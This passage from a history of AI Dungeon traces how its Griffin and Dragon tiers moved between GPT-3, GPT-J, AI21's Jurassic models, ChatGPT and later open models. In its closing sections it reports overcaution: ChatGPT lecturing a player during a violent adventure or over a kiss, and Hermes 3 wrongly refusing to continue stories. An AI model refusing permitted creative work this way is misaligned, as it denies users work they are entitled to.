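Some players had already found an alternative in NovelAI, a rival that appeared during the revolt over the filter that spring. It used GPT-Neo, an earlier open-weights model from the research group EleutherAI, so it did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. A reporter for Utah Business watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had reached alpha testing. Joining a Discord server is free, so we can't tell from this how many subscriptions Latitude lost.

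Latitude replaced Griffin with a version of GPT-J fine-tuned for the game. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021, came from the same research group, EleutherAI. A roadmap from Latitude lists "New Griffin (a fine-tuned GPT-J model)" among the changes shipped in the previous few months, along with more third-person stories in the fine-tuning data. The roadmap is undated but probably comes from around the end of 2021, since it refers to "a rollercoaster of a year" and includes plans for more options in image generation, which The Verge described as a recent feature that December.

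Whether free players got a larger model depends on which version of GPT-3 the old Griffin used. GPT-J is slightly smaller than EleutherAI's size estimate for curie and about 17 times as large as its estimate for ada.

Latitude's 2022 help page, *What is Griffin?*, says the new Griffin was fast and often unexpected, which could add interesting turns to a story but also mean more retries and editing. Because the model was small, Latitude could send more tokens with each request, so Griffin could take more of the story into account. Only paying players got this larger memory.

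### Jurassic-1 and the new Dragon

AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv startup, released Jurassic-1 in August 2021. The largest version, Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, less than 2% more than GPT-3. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* called it the largest and most sophisticated language model ever released for general use by developers. A forum post, *New GPT-3 competitor*, said Jurassic-1 didn't go much beyond GPT-3 apart from a larger vocabulary and a slightly optimised architecture.

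The main technical difference was Jurassic-1's vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, which AI21 said was at least five times as many as most models had. Some of these tokens covered whole phrases or names, so the model needed fewer tokens for the same text. Since each token takes a separate round of calculation, the model should produce a passage of a given length faster. More of a story should also fit into a context of a given number of tokens.

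OpenAI still had a waiting list, but anyone could sign up for AI21 Labs' open beta and start using Jumbo. However, AI21 capped how much text beta users could generate, and its staff reviewed every application for a custom model by hand. A game with thousands of daily players needed far more text than the cap allowed, so Latitude still needed AI21's approval.

Latitude contacted AI21 just after Jurassic-1 launched, according to AI21 Labs' customer case study, *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022). AI21 set up a prototype, and after some experiments Latitude offered the model to players as an alpha version. The next steps on the roadmap were a "Dragon-BETA" for Gold subscribers and then a full launch.

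Accounts differ slightly on when Latitude switched to AI21. Walton told CNBC, in a March 2023 article reposted on Newsio, that the company had done so by the end of 2021. But The Verge still described the paid tier as GPT-3 that December, and Latitude's roadmap listed both the beta and the launch as future work. Most likely, the change began around the end of the year and the full release came somewhat later.

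### Why Latitude could host one model and had to rent the other

The amount of memory each model needs explains much of the difference between the two moves. At two bytes per parameter, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 12 GB | Yes |
| Jurassic-1 Grande | 17 billion | 34 GB | No |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | No |
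| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | 356 GB | No |

Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for this work at the time, came with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-J fits easily on one. Jumbo needs at least five of the 80-gigabyte version just to hold its parameters, not counting memory for the text it is working on. CNBC gives a price of $10,000 a chip, so the chips for a single copy of Jumbo cost at least $50,000, and a busy game needs many copies.

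Latitude could host GPT-J because the model was small and EleutherAI had published it. Dragon later used Grande, the smaller Jurassic-1 model. Grande would have fitted in a single chip's memory, but Latitude still had to rent it because AI21 kept the weights and ran its customers' models on its own service.

### Content and cost as reasons for leaving

AI21's case study says Latitude left OpenAI mainly because of content restrictions. It claims that OpenAI's "policy of non-violence" restricted quests, swords and fights, and that a role-playing game without weapons was impossible.

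This competitor's account is exaggerated. Players had been fighting dragons on GPT-3 since July 2020, and the August 2021 agreement let them continue when OpenAI's filter flagged the content. Ryan Seamons, Latitude's vice president of product, did not mention violence in the quotations AI21 printed. He said that Latitude wanted a partner who "understands the nuances of the creative use case". The case study also leaves out sexual content, which had caused the dispute, understandably so, since a company selling to other businesses would rather advertise its tolerance of fantasy violence.

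Still, Latitude had made the same basic complaint about OpenAI's filters. According to AI Dungeon's help page on the dispute, Latitude now has stricter data-privacy arrangements with its suppliers and no longer depends on a single one. OpenAI's ban on adult content in November 2021 gave Latitude another reason to leave, but Latitude had already approached AI21 around the time Jurassic-1 launched in August.

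Walton emphasised cost to CNBC, estimating that at the peak in 2021 Latitude was spending nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI's models and Amazon's servers, about as much as it spent on employees. Some of this paid for promotional copy that content marketers were using AI Dungeon to write. After Latitude switched to AI21 and added free open models, its monthly bill for generative AI fell to less than $100,000.

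These two figures may not cover the same costs, since the first includes Amazon's servers and the second may not. They also don't fit well with a Latitude spokesperson's figure of about half a cent per call on "a couple million requests per day". Two million requests at half a cent each cost $10,000 a day, or about $300,000 a month, well above Walton's peak. Perhaps there were fewer requests on most days, or the cheaper calls to Griffin brought the average down.

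These numbers are rough, but they show why heavy players were a problem. At half a cent per call, a $10 monthly subscription covers 2,000 calls, or about 67 a day. The average adventure in the researcher's 2021 sample had about 21 player inputs, so a subscriber who played more than three such adventures a day would have cost Latitude more than the subscription brought in.

Content rules and the risk of losing its only supplier explain Latitude's break with OpenAI better than cost alone. Jumbo was as large as GPT-3 and should have needed about as much computing power, so any saving from the first switch had to come mainly from AI21's pricing or Jumbo's larger vocabulary. If money had been the only problem, Latitude could have moved Dragon to one of OpenAI's smaller models. The largest savings probably came later, when Latitude stopped using a model of that size.

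### From Jumbo to Grande

By December 2022 Latitude had moved Dragon from Jumbo to Grande, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. According to AI21's case study, its team concluded after several experiments that the game did not need such a large model. Grande was cheaper and responded faster.

Latitude used some of the savings on a method called Hydra, which generates several replies to a player's input and shows the player the best one. This automates part of what players already did with the retry button. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Grande can generate about ten replies with the computing Jumbo needs for one. Hydra's results depend on how it picks the best reply, which the case study doesn't explain.

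AI21 says that Grande produced better text than GPT-J or OpenAI's curie, and that with Hydra its quality was similar to larger models'. The first claim is plausible, since Grande had more than twice as many parameters as either. But AI21 was advertising its own product and published no test results for either claim. It also doesn't say whether it compared Hydra with single replies from Jumbo. Jumbo would presumably also have improved with several attempts.

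Latitude's help page *What is Dragon?*, written after Dragon had moved to a later model of the same size, says that Dragon recognised references Griffin missed, remembered more of the story and needed fewer retries. John Breeden mostly agreed in his Game Industry News review, *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling*, writing that Griffin "never really improved from those early days" while Dragon got much better over the years. But Dragon sometimes took 15 or 20 seconds to reply, and Breeden thought it was better suited to helping someone write a book than to exploring a dungeon.

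These accounts don't show whether Dragon was better or worse than it had been on GPT-3. Breeden judged the tiers over several years without distinguishing between the models they ran on, and Latitude compared Dragon only with Griffin.

### Jurassic-2 and the return of OpenAI

AI21 released Jurassic-2 in March 2023. *AI21 Debuts New Generative AI Large Language Model Jurassic-2 and APIs* (2023) reports the company's claims that the new Jumbo responded 30% faster than the old one and that the models were better at following instructions. AI21 later renamed the models Ultra, Mid and Light, and Dragon ran on the 17-billion-parameter Mid.

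Players had been complaining about clichés and repetition. Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* (2024) records a new version of Dragon on 24 August 2023 that did 5–10% better than the old one in blind tests. Griffin got new fine-tuning a week later.

OpenAI's prices had meanwhile fallen. CNBC reported in March 2023 that OpenAI charged a fifth of a cent for about 750 words, and a Latitude spokesperson called this "a huge change we're excited to see". In October, according to its *Product Updates* (2023), Latitude changed the game's default model for new subscribers from Dragon to OpenAI's ChatGPT, less than two years after it had left OpenAI.

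But OpenAI's rules no longer applied to the whole game. The same updates fixed bugs that had let players combine ChatGPT with the "mature" content setting. Players who wanted mature stories had to choose another model, and the game prompted them to do so.

ChatGPT itself also refused some requests. Breeden found its stories more consistent than Dragon's, but when he tried to play a violent adventure, it interrupted the game with a lecture about the sanctity of life. He wrote that even a kiss could trigger this response. Around the same time, Latitude retired Wyvern, a middle tier that Breeden considered the best for traditional Dungeons & Dragons stories.

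### Open models replace Griffin and Dragon

In December 2023 Latitude added two open models. MythoMax, based on Meta's Llama 2, had 13 billion parameters and was available to everyone. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, had 46.7 billion parameters and was available only to subscribers. Breeden liked both, and thought Mixtral was clearly better than Dragon. OpenAI's models remained an option, and in February 2024 Latitude added GPT-4 Turbo for its two most expensive subscriptions.

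Free players quickly moved away from Griffin. In *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon*, Latitude reported that six times as many players were using MythoMax or Tiefighter, another Llama 2 model, as Griffin. In preference tests, players chose MythoMax's replies 50% more often than Griffin's. If each test offered one reply from each model, MythoMax won about 60% of the time, a smaller advantage than the difference in usage. In Latitude's evaluations, MythoMax, a free open model, also outperformed Dragon, which Latitude rented from AI21 for its subscribers.

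Latitude made MythoMax the default for free players but kept Griffin for those who had recently chosen it. By April 2025 neither Griffin nor Dragon appeared in the list of text models in Latitude's *What are the different AI models in AI Dungeon?*

In 2026 the game offers more than a dozen models. Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* lists models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Google, as well as versions of Meta's Llama and the Chinese GLM. It lists none from OpenAI or AI21, although Latitude does not disclose which models its "Dynamic" options switch between. Free players can use DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, over 100 billion more than GPT-3. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 13 billion), so it needs much less computation than its total size suggests.

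Latitude has fine-tuned several of these models with an outside collaborator. One of them, Equinox, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 trained partly to refuse less often. Refusals remain a problem with some of the others. Latitude warns that Hermes 3, a version of Llama, sometimes declines to continue a story because it wrongly detects mature or violent content, and suggests instructions players can add to prevent this.
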